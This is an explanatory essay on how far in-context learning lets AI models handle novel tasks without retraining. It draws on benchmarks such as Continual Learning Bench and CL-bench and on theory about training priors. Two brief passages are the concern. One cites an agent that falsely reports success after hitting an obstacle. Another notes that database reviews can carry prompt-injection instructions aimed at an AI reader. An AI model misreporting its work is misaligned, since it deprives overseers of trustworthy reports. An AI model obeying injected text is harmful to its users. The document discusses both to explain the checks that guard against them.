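# Whether in-context learning lets AI systems adapt to novel situations without retraining

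## What adapting without retraining means

In-context learning is a change in an AI model's behavior that comes from its input, without any change to the model's weights. Developers rely on it whenever a system has to handle something its training did not cover, such as a company's private files or software released last week. The limits of in-context learning determine how much a deployed system can handle before someone has to train a new one.

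One task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives a software agent an undocumented database. The agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The database has ten tables of product reviews and product details for office products, electronics and musical instruments. Electronics reviews are in a table named g2_reviews, where a column labelled vrf records whether the reviewer bought the item (1 for yes, 0 for no). Electronics prices are in whole cents and the other prices are in decimal dollars, but the column name, prc, doesn't indicate the unit. An agent that assumes all prices are in dollars will report a $20 cable as costing $2,000.

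The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent that noted the table and column names during earlier questions gets the answer, 18,743, with a single query. An agent starting fresh, even if it runs on the same model, needs two or three because it has to find those names first.

### What changes and what stays fixed

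A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what text comes next. Training sets the weights, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as having two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from vast amounts of text. Its ability to conjugate French verbs or write SQL (the standard language for querying databases) starts there. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, gives helpful answers and avoids harmful ones. After the developer releases the model, ordinary use does not change the weights.

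The context is everything the model can read while producing its next output: instructions, examples, documents, past actions and whatever reasoning it has kept. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, divides everything a model can draw on between these two stores, the weights and the current context. The model processes the whole context again on every turn of a conversation. So by question eight, the agent in the database is rereading the record of the first seven at every step, and it gains no lasting familiarity with the database. Anthropic's current flagship models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

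The idea took its present form in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's context, without updating any weights. The results sometimes rivalled those of models fine-tuned for the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper, describes pretraining as an outer loop that builds up skills over a huge body of text. It calls the inner loop, which runs within a single passage, in-context learning.

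In-context learning was attractive partly because fine-tuning typically takes thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and a model fitted closely to one narrow dataset may do badly on anything outside it. Such failures are due to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. The pretraining distribution is the range and frequency of data and tasks in a model's initial training, and an out-of-distribution task is one whose inputs or underlying rule fall outside what training covered. Distribution shift can still be a problem for in-context learning, because although training no longer has to cover the task itself, it must have covered enough relevant material for the model to learn the task from a few examples or a document.

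Worked examples are only one thing a context can hold. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count any use of earlier material in a sequence that improves later predictions, provided the model acquired the ability by training across many sequences. Their criterion compares two ideal predictors. One sees only the current input and its position in the sequence. The other sees everything up to that point. Write L(now) and L(history) for their average errors. Wherever

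L(history) < L(now)

the earlier material carries something worth using, and training on sequences of that kind will, they propose, give rise to some form of in-context learning. The definition takes in working out what "it" refers to in a sentence as well as finding one's way around a stranger's database.

Lampinen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that "learning", used this broadly, may seem to have lost its meaning. They answer that a model has learned something in a meaningful sense if it meets a truly new definition in its context and then uses it to answer questions correctly. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) also concludes, on mathematical grounds, that in-context learning is learning. But in its large set of experiments, which accounted for memorisation and distribution shift, models had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. That limit matters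 more than whether the process is called learning, and its extent depends a good deal on what exactly is new.

### Four kinds of novelty

The agent doesn't yet know that electronics reviews are stored in g2_reviews, but it already has every skill it needs to use that fact. Only the name g2_reviews is missing from its weights, and one line of text supplies it.

Suppose an agent is asked for the average price of the musical instruments that verified buyers reviewed in a given year. It has to join tables, filter on a flag, convert a timestamp and take an average. Its training covered each of these operations many times, but very likely never in this order over tables like these. The agent can fail at this new combination even when every operation is familiar.

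It is harder to tell whether a system has learned a new rule, because a rule also covers cases the system has not yet seen. In another task from the same benchmark, an agent plays poker against an opponent with a fixed policy, such as calling every bet and never folding, and has to infer the policy from a run of hands. A system can appear to have learned a rule when it has only copied patterns from the examples. To check for this, Lampinen and colleagues suggest tests such as teaching a model a function on whole numbers, then asking it to apply the same function to fractions, letters or subway stops. A model that has only matched the surface features of the examples should do badly. In simple cases, models can apply a function to new kinds of input.

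A new goal changes what counts as success. In the database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the query budget that the agent used, so it scores about 0.93 after one query and 0.80 after three. Looking over every table before answering is sensible on most jobs, but here it loses points. A user can state a goal like this in one sentence. Otherwise, the system has to infer it from feedback. A wrong inference about the goal tends to do more damage than a wrong fact, because every later step then works toward the wrong goal.

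The boundaries between these are not sharp. An agent can learn that electronics prices are in cents by reading it in a manual. Without a manual, it might notice that cables seem to cost as much as pianos and work out why, which means inferring a rule from evidence and is usually harder. The agent may write the same sentence in its notes either way.

### New to which model

Whether a situation is novel depends on what the particular model was trained on. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum that runs from examples in the context that come from the same distribution as the training text, through recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to learning a skill from scratch. They thought that using invented words probably belonged near the learning-from-scratch end, and that translation could not, because a model must already have seen both languages in training.

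The review database is only partly novel. Its contents come from a public dataset of Amazon products and reviews, and a model may well have seen parts of it. Asawa and colleagues added the novelty by abbreviating the column names, switching the units in one product group and giving different groups different sets of tables. Their paper is now public too, so a future model that trains on it will have already seen the abbreviation vrf.

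Checking whether test examples appear in the training data requires access to that data, which OpenAI had in 2020 for its own model. One of its tests used Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. OpenAI flagged 45% of the examples as possible overlaps and, on inspecting them by hand, found 132 of the schemas in the training data in a different format. Performance was only 2.6% lower on the unflagged examples, so the contamination seems to have mattered little in that case. Several other tests were almost entirely in the training data, and OpenAI left those results out.

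Outsiders can seldom do the same for a commercial model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

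The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* surveys 80 of these summaries, reports vague and incomplete information in them, and lists 46 models that appear to have none. Even full compliance would not settle whether a task was new to a model. The official template sets different levels of detail for different data sources to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Such a summary can show what types of data were used, but it is not designed to show whether they included a particular puzzle.

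An outsider who wants a task that is new to a commercial model therefore has to make one, either by writing it after the model's training ended and keeping it private, or by disguising familiar material, as the database's designers did.

### The software around the model

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a database or save a file. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, does that. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as the part of an agent that decides what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where to store information and when to stop. In Anthropic's glossary, for example, the coding agent Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness runs a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action and checks the result until the task is done.

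Definitions differ a little. For de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, software counts as a harness only if it has such a loop, tools that act on an outside environment, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The harness is engineering around the model and leaves the weights alone. (An older use of the word, for software that puts a model through a test and grades it, is still common. That kind of harness measures a system after the work is over.)

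Context management is the part of the harness that most directly affects how a system handles novelty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats every other component as serving it, and describes its aim as giving the model, at each step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. An engineer can probably get close to that in a familiar setting, but in an unfamiliar one the harness has to select context without anyone knowing beforehand which details will be useful.

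Selection can fail when the context nears its limit and Claude Code performs compaction, replacing older context with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. An agent could have lost what it worked out about cents at question 3 by question 30, even though its weights hadn't changed. So it is often imprecise to say that the model adapted. The model and harness adapt together, and the same weights can do well in one harness and badly in another.

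### Within a task, across tasks, and by a new release

Adaptation within one task happens in the context. For example, an agent tries a query, gets an error, and corrects the column name. The lesson is lost when the session ends unless something saves it, because each new Claude Code session starts with no history of earlier conversations.

For a model to use a lesson in the next task, the harness has to store the lesson and add it to the model's context. In Claude Code, the model writes notes to a file, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, load at the start of every session. This still counts as adapting without retraining, but it works only if the model writes down the right things and the notes stay accurate.

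The slow way to improve an AI system is for the developer to train a new model, with new weights that every customer receives. If this year's model fails on a company's database and next year's succeeds, the system has improved, but this is poor evidence that it can adapt without retraining, because it was retrained in between. Notes in one company's files affect the next model's weights only if the developer trains on them.

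Some methods fall between in-context learning and retraining, such as test-time training, which briefly updates the weights on material from the current task. Lampinen and colleagues consider the line between such methods and in-context learning partly an artefact of how people currently build models. They also think the line matters in practice, because current models generalise differently depending on whether they read information in context or learned it in training.

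### What a user needs to know

Anyone who gives an agent an unfamiliar database wants to know whether the agent will cope and, if it doesn't, whether anything will reveal the failure. If the agent gets a table name wrong, it sees an error message and can try again. If it mistakes cents for dollars, the query returns a wrong number without an error. The office products data also includes a deliberately planted average-rating column that is out of date and covers only 30% of the products, and a query on that column runs without an error too.

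De Macedo describes an agent that hits an obstacle and falsely reports success, and recommends using ordinary code to check what actually happened, since asking the model to be truthful is the weakest control. This seems right, but it is hard to do in a new setting because the person writing the check has to know what a correct answer would look like.

The agent can also pick up hostile instructions through the same context in which it discovers that vrf means "verified". The tables in this database hold reviews written by strangers, and a review can contain instructions for any AI system that reads it. Anthropic uses the term "prompt injection" for hostile instructions hidden in files, web pages or tool results.

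## How training limits what examples in a prompt can teach

An agent that finds a phone cable priced at 2000 in a database will probably infer quickly that the column is in cents, because many databases store prices that way and the model's training data included descriptions of many of them. If the column instead held the dollar price multiplied by the number of letters in the product's name, every row would still contain evidence for the rule, but the agent would need much longer to find it, if it found it at all. The two rules differ mainly in how much probability the model gives them as a result of training.

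### Weighing the rules that training supplied

The usual way to make this precise is Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor starts with a weight for every rule it considers, which statisticians call the rule's prior, and adjusts the weights as examples come in. For a language model, training sets the priors. If D is the set of examples in the prompt, the weight of a rule r after those examples is

P(r | D) = P(r) × P(D | r) / Σ P(s) × P(D | s)

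where P(r) is the prior, P(D | r) is the probability of the examples if r is the true rule, and the sum runs over every rule s that the predictor considers. The prediction for a new input x is an average over all the rules, each counted by its current weight:

prediction(x) = Σ P(r | D) × r(x)

Training may lead a language model to follow this formula without anyone programming it in, because a network trained to predict the next item in sequences from many different tasks gets its lowest possible average error by doing what the formula does. Azizian and Hasan (2026) note in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that much of the theory in this area assumes models come close to this ideal, and that several experiments support the assumption. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treated pretraining text as a mixture of hidden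 tasks and proved that, under mild conditions, a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples even when the prompt looks very different from the training text. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

If P(r) is zero, then P(r) × P(D | r) is zero however well r fits the examples, and adding more examples won't change that.

Take a learner whose only rules are straight lines through the origin, y = wx, and show it the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). Most people would recognise the squares. The learner can only choose w, and least squares, the standard method, picks the value that makes the total squared error smallest:

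w = (1×1 + 2×4 + 3×9) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 36/14 ≈ 2.57

At x = 4 the learner predicts 10.3, but the true value is 16. Adding (4, 16) as an example makes the line steeper, raising w to 100/30, or 3.33. The prediction at x = 5 is still too low, at 16.7 instead of 25. The learner is making the best possible use of its examples, but it can only fit a straight line.

Suppose the learner's rules also include y = x², with a prior of only 1%, and the best-fitting line has the other 99%. (A full treatment would spread that 99% over every value of w. Using only the best one simplifies the arithmetic and favours the line.) Suppose too that the outputs contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the first three points, the line's squared errors add up to 5.43 and the curve's to zero, so the points are about 15 times more probable under the curve, since e^(5.43/2) ≈ 15. This raises the curve's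 weight from 1% to about 13%, but moves the prediction at x = 4 only from 10.3 to 11.0. After the fourth point, the best line has a total squared error of 20.7, the ratio is about 31,000, and the curve has 99.7% of the weight. The learner then predicts 24.97 at x = 5.

So a rule that training made unlikely costs a few extra examples, while a rule that it left out stays out of reach. Azizian and Hasan proved a general version. After T examples, an ideal predictor's error in identifying the true rule is at most a constant times

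log(1/prior) / T

plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. The logarithm is good news for rare rules. If training makes a rule a million times less likely, log(1/prior) grows by only about 14. When the prior is exactly zero, though, the error no longer shrinks to nothing as examples accumulate.

The Bayesian account is compatible with optimism about in-context learning. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) starts from the same view of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, and proves that they can adjust to the difficulty of each task and stay accurate under certain mismatches between training and use. Whether the account justifies optimism depends on which rules have a prior probability above zero, and nobody can determine that from the weights of a commercial model.

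### Small models and unfamiliar functions

To study how training limits in-context learning, researchers train small models from scratch on rules they choose. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) established this approach in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained transformers on lists of inputs and outputs from linear functions, and the models could then learn new linear functions from examples in a prompt about as well as least squares does. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this ability depended on how many functions a model had trained on. Past a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 different linear functions, a model could also learn ones outside its training set.

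Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pretraining data mixtures enable narrow model selection capabilities in transformer models* that models chose well among the families of functions in their training but struggled with functions outside them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that transformers coped with mild distribution shifts but did much worse under severe ones.

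Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested how models handle families of functions they were never trained on. They trained three models from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained one only on linear functions of 20 variables, another only on quadratic functions (which square each variable first), and the third only on small two-layer neural networks. They then tested each model on all three families, with up to 100 examples in its context.

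Each model's error fell almost to zero on the family of functions it was trained on. On another family, it did about as well as a function from its own family fitted to the same examples. The model trained on linear functions in effect answered a quadratic problem with the best-fitting line, as the learner above did with 2.57.

Fitting 20 coefficients tends to go badly wrong with exactly 20 examples, because the data are just enough to determine the coefficients, with none left over to average out errors. Wang and colleagues' linear and quadratic models both showed a spike in error at 20 examples when tested on an unfamiliar family of functions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

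Wang and colleagues raised the number of linear training functions to a million, far past the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found, but saw no improvement on quadratics or neural networks. Training on several families helped, within limits. When they tested a model trained on all three families on four others, including cubic and square-root functions, it roughly matched the best single-family model on each. They also proved, for a simpler mixture of linear functions, that the weight moves toward training functions that have low error on the examples and whose inputs resemble those in the prompt. This is close to what the Bayesian formula implies.

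Large language models can sort reviews into "foo" and "bar" when a prompt uses those words in place of "positive" and "negative", which presumably no training text taught them to do. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models use a familiar judgement to work out which earlier examples resemble the new one, then copy the label. To test this, they trained small models to compute a linear function, round the result to get a class, and output a vector that stood for that class. The assignment of vectors to classes changed from prompt to prompt. Models trained on a wider range of labels did better on labels they had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the wider range no longer helped, even though the prompt contained the right label vectors.

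A new name for a familiar thing is therefore much easier to learn than a new rule. For example, the office products database uses the column name vrf for verified purchases, a concept the model already knows.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They sorted 1,000 entries from its vocabulary into ten classes using a random linear rule, which used 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each entry inside the model. Even with many hundreds of examples, the model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from random guessing. It did far better when the same pairs kept repeating and it only had to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. A small GPT-2 trained on this kind of classification did it well, so the task is possible for a transformer.

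This seems weaker evidence than the experiments with functions. The rule depends on internal coordinates that no text describes, so the words and their classes would look arbitrary to a person. Llama-3-8B's failure shows that it can't learn from a prompt some rules that a transformer could have learned in training, but it is little evidence about rules that a person could put into words. A smaller test in the same paper is easier to interpret. The examples called for the answer to a question, such as a country's capital, spelled backwards. Llama-3-8B more often reversed the word in the question, though it didn't do either reliably. Answering and reversing are both familiar operations, but the model tended to replace the rarer combination with the more common one.

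### How wide training has to be

The zero-prior argument assumes that a model's priors match its training data exactly, so anything absent from the data has zero prior probability. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this assumption is wrong.

Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers on linear functions of ten variables. If one ignores overall size, each function is a direction in ten-dimensional space, or a point on a sphere. Each transformer was trained on functions from a cap around the same pole. The smallest cap reached 15 degrees from the pole, each of the others reached 15 degrees further than the one before, and the last covered the whole sphere. Every context held 50 examples. The researchers then tested the models on functions from narrow bands all over the sphere.

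Models trained on small caps did well inside the cap and badly far outside it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, the model did well everywhere, even next to the opposite pole, which is at least 55 degrees from anything in its training. With noise in the outputs, the threshold was about 135 degrees. An ideal Bayesian predictor with the same training could not have done this because its prior is zero outside the cap, so at best it would choose the point inside the cap nearest to the right answer. The transformers did better outside the cap because they had not matched their training distribution exactly.

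A 120-degree cap covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary sphere and about 94% in ten dimensions. The models had therefore seen most of the space before they generalized to the rest, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. But the threshold stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, so generalizing doesn't simply require training on a fixed share of the surface. The threshold also stayed the same in models with two, three and ten layers, which suggests that deeper models don't need less coverage, at least at these sizes.

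The number of training functions mattered as well as their spread. In a grid of 480 models, those trained on few functions from a wide cap tended to memorise them and did badly on new ones. Models trained on many functions from a narrow cap could learn new functions inside it, but only models trained on enough functions from a wide enough cap could learn functions outside it. Given only a few examples of a function from inside the cap, models trained on a narrow cap beat least squares, because their strong priors made up for the missing data.

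All the functions in that main experiment were linear. Goddard and colleagues found similar thresholds for yes-or-no classification and for small neural networks, but in each case the test functions belonged to the same family as the training functions. So their results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose models failed when the family changed.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that covers both results. If a model has trained on functions A and B, then a mixture such as 0.6A + 0.8B lies within what mathematicians call their span, even if no training example ever mixed the two. Kwon and colleagues trained a simplified transformer, in theory, on several separate groups of linear functions. They proved that with enough examples its error on such mixtures falls to the level of the noise, although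 the mixtures had zero probability in training. For functions outside the span, the error with unlimited examples is

q × sin²(θ) + noise

where q is the number of dimensions that the training functions span and θ is the angle between the new functions and that span. Their experiments used q = 10. At 30 degrees the formula leaves an error of 2.5 however long the prompt gets, and at 90 degrees it leaves 10, which is what a model would get by answering zero every time. GPT-2 models followed the same pattern, and so did models trained on cosine curves and on polynomials.

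On this view, Goddard and colleagues' models succeeded because every linear function is a mixture of functions in the cap, and Wang and colleagues' models failed because no mixture of linear functions makes a quadratic. This is probably part of the explanation, but span can't be all of it. A 15-degree cap contains ten independent directions, so it spans the entire space, yet the model trained on it still failed outside the cap. Yadlowsky and colleagues also reported failures on blends of training functions. A model seems to need both the component functions and enough variety in training to favor learning a general method. Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, found something similar in arithmetic of the form z = ax + by. Their model could solve tasks that training had partly covered, and more variety improved it, but it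 did not extrapolate to wholly new tasks.

How often training includes unusual tasks also matters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) proposed that in-context learning arises partly from the statistics of the training data, since nobody designs language models specifically to do it. Azizian and Hasan worked out the effect of a heavy-tailed distribution of training tasks, in which extreme cases are rare but not vanishingly so. For a new task at distance s from the typical one, the part of the error that depends on the prior grows roughly as s²/T if the training tasks follow a normal distribution, but only as 4 log(s)/T if they follow a heavy-tailed one (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom). At a distance of 10, leaving out constants, these terms are 100/T and 9.2/T.

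Their experiments on linear functions were consistent with this. The researchers gave all the training distributions the same variance, then moved the test tasks further and further from the training tasks. Models trained on the normal distribution did best when the shift was small, and models trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best when it was large.

Heavy-tailed distributions require more training tasks, however, and their advantage on distant tasks disappeared when there were few. Data in which each value depends on a long history also required more training tasks. When Azizian and Hasan cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500, the error tripled for a process with strong long-range dependence and barely changed for one with weak dependence.

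In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error in a simplified transformer and showed that more diverse training tasks can improve or harm performance, depending on how well the training tasks line up with the test tasks. A developer who knows exactly what tasks a model will face should train it on those, but the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know, and so has much more reason to train on a wide range of tasks.

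### Ready-made language models on artificial symbols

Researchers who train small models from scratch can see the priors, but they are studying models that nobody uses. De Wynter instead tested four existing language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks built from artificial strings, so that knowledge of the world would help them little. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples. The test strings came from the same distribution as the examples or from one of four increasingly distant ones. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

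Eight of the tasks were yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so guessing would score about 50%. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items in case the models had memorised anything, so a model with the right rule would score 95%.

| Task | Best average accuracy of the four models | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain a given pattern? | 94% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | not tested |
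| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
| Do given moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77% | not tested |
| Do given operations on a stack produce the stated result? | 73% | 72% |
| Do given moves lead through a maze? | 63% | not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 72% |
| What is a vending machine's final balance? | 16% | not tested |

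The simple methods, such as decision trees and nearest neighbours, are decades old and learned each task from scratch using 2,000 training items. The language models had at most 100 examples, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them, but a learner that had found the rule for reversing a string would score higher than 61%.

Performance also varied strangely between similar tasks. The models' scores on finding a pattern and checking a route through a maze were 31 points apart, even though the same simple type of machine, one that reads its input once and keeps no separate memory, can do both.

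Accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people often put in a prompt. With that many examples, accuracy stayed close to that of the normal prompts even when De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, so the models were evidently working out the task from the examples.

The models did not always learn the rule from the examples. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out intermediate steps. The average slope was −1.4 for those prompts and −0.4 for examples without instructions, although the chain-of-thought figure varied a great deal. De Wynter's explanation is that the models pick up statistical regularities in the examples, and that worked steps make them rely more on the particular examples shown.

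One limitation of the study, which de Wynter acknowledges, is that taking the meaning out of the strings removes what language models are best at. Another is that the four models date from 2023 and 2024, each had a single call per question, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A current agent with a code tool would count the zeros in a string with one line of Python. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better in this set-up but to remain brittle and inconsistent on complex tasks, though the experiments don't test that prediction.

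### From small models to frontier models

Researchers often study these limits in small models for practical reasons. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), which drew on more than 1,700 training runs, points out that frontier models cost too much to train repeatedly and that their training data are opaque. It is still unclear whether a limit found in a model trained only on linear functions applies to one trained on much of the internet.

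A frontier model shown 1, 4, 9 will answer 16. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because squares are common in the model's training data, but it illustrates how few everyday rules have a prior probability of zero in such a model.

Composition further widens the range of rules that examples can teach. Suppose a model knows 100 basic operations and can chain them into longer rules, with each operation equally likely at every step. A particular chain of five then has a prior of one in ten billion. The bound that Azizian and Hasan proved depends on the natural logarithm of the prior's inverse, which is about 23 for this chain and 4.6 for a single operation. By that measure, a five-step rule needs about five times as many examples as a one-step rule. If frontier models work anything like this, they could learn an enormous number of rules that no training document contains.

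The bound describes an ideal predictor with unlimited computation to weigh every candidate, but a real model has to find the right chain among ten billion. Written reasoning probably helps, since it lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples, and try another.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models formed internal representations of a structure described in their context but largely couldn't use them for a further task. Frontier reasoning models did better, especially when the structure was a simple line, and the paper suggests that writing out the reasoning may give models another way to store and use what they learn from the context. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and Aioanei, 2026) reports a related effect on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns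 one grid into another. When small models wrote the rule as a program, they solved some puzzles they had not solved by producing the grid directly.

Both findings are consistent with the optimistic view that training has given frontier models nearly all the parts they need. On this view, the remaining limits come mostly from searching for the right way to combine those parts, and they will shrink as models reason for longer.

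On the pessimistic reading, models need both the parts and practice at combining them in roughly the right form. The same grid study supports this, since accuracy fell sharply outside the training distribution even when the rule stayed the same and only the size of the grid changed. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tried to teach composition directly by training language models of between 1.7 and 8 billion weights on synthetic documents about invented word endings. Each document defined the endings, showed some combinations of them, and then gave the answers for combinations it had held back. The models improved on problems in that form but showed no gain on outside tests of composition, and the scores of two larger models fell on one of those tests. On this reading, frontier models look general mainly because their training has covered so many forms.

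Neither study used a frontier model, and the frontier results on written reasoning don't include a record of what the models were trained on. CL-bench, which tests learning from supplied documents, and ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning by acting in unfamiliar games, measure frontier models more directly, but their scores can't show whether a model learned a new rule or one that resembles something in its training data. A clean test, which only a few companies could afford, would train a frontier-sized model on data with a whole family of rules removed, then try to teach it those rules in the prompt.

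The optimistic reading seems right about what frontier models can represent, and the pessimistic one about what they will try first. A model can in principle learn a rule with a very small prior, but until the evidence against the familiar rules is strong, it will tend to answer with whichever familiar rule fits best. That answer can look reasonable. A user can't tell from 10.3 alone that the learner has no concept of squares, and to find out would have to leave a known example out of the prompt and ask the model for its answer.

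## Learning new facts and rules from supplied material

A user who knows the rule can write it into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer from 1, 4 and 9 that the rule is squaring. Much of the material companies give deployed models states rules and facts directly, as manuals, policies, price lists and software documentation do. The model still has to find the relevant passage, interpret it, follow it over anything conflicting it learned in training, and apply it to the case at hand.

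Models often fail at some stage of learning from supplied material. On CL-bench, which tests this ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first in May 2026, solving 27.9% of the tasks, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter of benchmark results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 36 models, with 20.8%. Stronger models have come out since, so the record is probably higher now.

One of the tasks concerns a fictional drone company. The context contains the documentation for its control software, and the user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998 in gusting wind. The user also demands a function called force_launch_override() to skip the safety checks, but the documentation contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro detected this and refused to use it. Its alternative workflow omitted a legally required request for airspace, although its explanation mentioned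 a related error code, and did not fill in the drone or the sector. The response met two of the four marking criteria. Gemini had evidently found the right document and interpreted much of it correctly but failed to apply it.

### What CL-bench tests

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 marking criteria. Specialists wrote them for the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some real material, such as scientific definitions, and took the rest from niche or very recent documents. The average input is about 10,400 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. About half the tasks come in sequences in which later tasks depend on earlier ones.

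As a control, the researchers posed the tasks without the contexts, and the solving rate fell below 1%, so the contexts are necessary. Dou and colleagues say that the contexts supply new knowledge, while the reasoning skills for using it come from the model.

They tested ten models from 2025, all in reasoning mode. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Criteria per task | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
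|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | 190 | 663 | 16.7 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Applying a system of rules | 140 | 566 | 14.6 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Carrying out a procedure | 100 | 471 | 20.1 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Discovery from data, and simulation | 70 | 199 | 13.7 | 18.1% | 11.7% |

In the first three categories, the document states the information the model needs. Every model did worse in the last category, where it has to work out a law from measurements or reason inside a simulated environment.

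The form of the material matters as well as its subject. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required looking up and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Models did much worse on legal advice, which requires identifying the parties and weighing evidence. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on these tasks than on those involving legal provisions. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, partly because it more often broke constraints stated explicitly in the material.

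The contexts are now public, so later models may have trained on them. In *Hy3 preview*, Tencent reports that it built the test from its own business scenarios and that its new model has made solid gains in context learning. There is nothing wrong with that, but gains by Tencent's models on Tencent's test are weaker evidence than gains by anyone else's. (An earlier Tencent model, which came out before the test data were final, scored an unremarkable 17.2%.)

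### How strict marking affects the score

A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve a task with n criteria with probability

P(solved) = p^n

For n = 16.6, a solving rate of 27.9% corresponds to p of about 0.93. On this reading, GPT-5.4 gets nearly everything right and fails most tasks because of one or two details.

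That reading is too generous, because failures aren't independent. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists six systems built on the smaller model GPT-5-mini. They met between 51% and 63% of the criteria and solved between 12% and 26% of the tasks. If failures were independent, a system that met 63% of the criteria would solve about one task in 2,000. Some of the difference arises because many tasks have far fewer than 16.6 criteria, but most of it is probably because failures cluster. These systems get some tasks entirely right and miss many criteria on others.

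Strict marking can't explain the differences between categories, because procedures have the most criteria per task and the highest average score, while discovery has the fewest criteria and the lowest average score. But strict marking does weaken the test without context as a control. A model that could meet half the criteria from memory would still solve almost no tasks in that test, so a solve rate below 1% doesn't show that the material was entirely unfamiliar.

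The marker is itself a language model, GPT-5.1. Two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 of its assessments found over 90% of them accurate. Small errors matter more here than in most tests because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole answer. If the marker wrongly failed only 1% of criteria, a perfect answer would fail about 15% of the time. The checks are too coarse to rule out a distortion at least that large.

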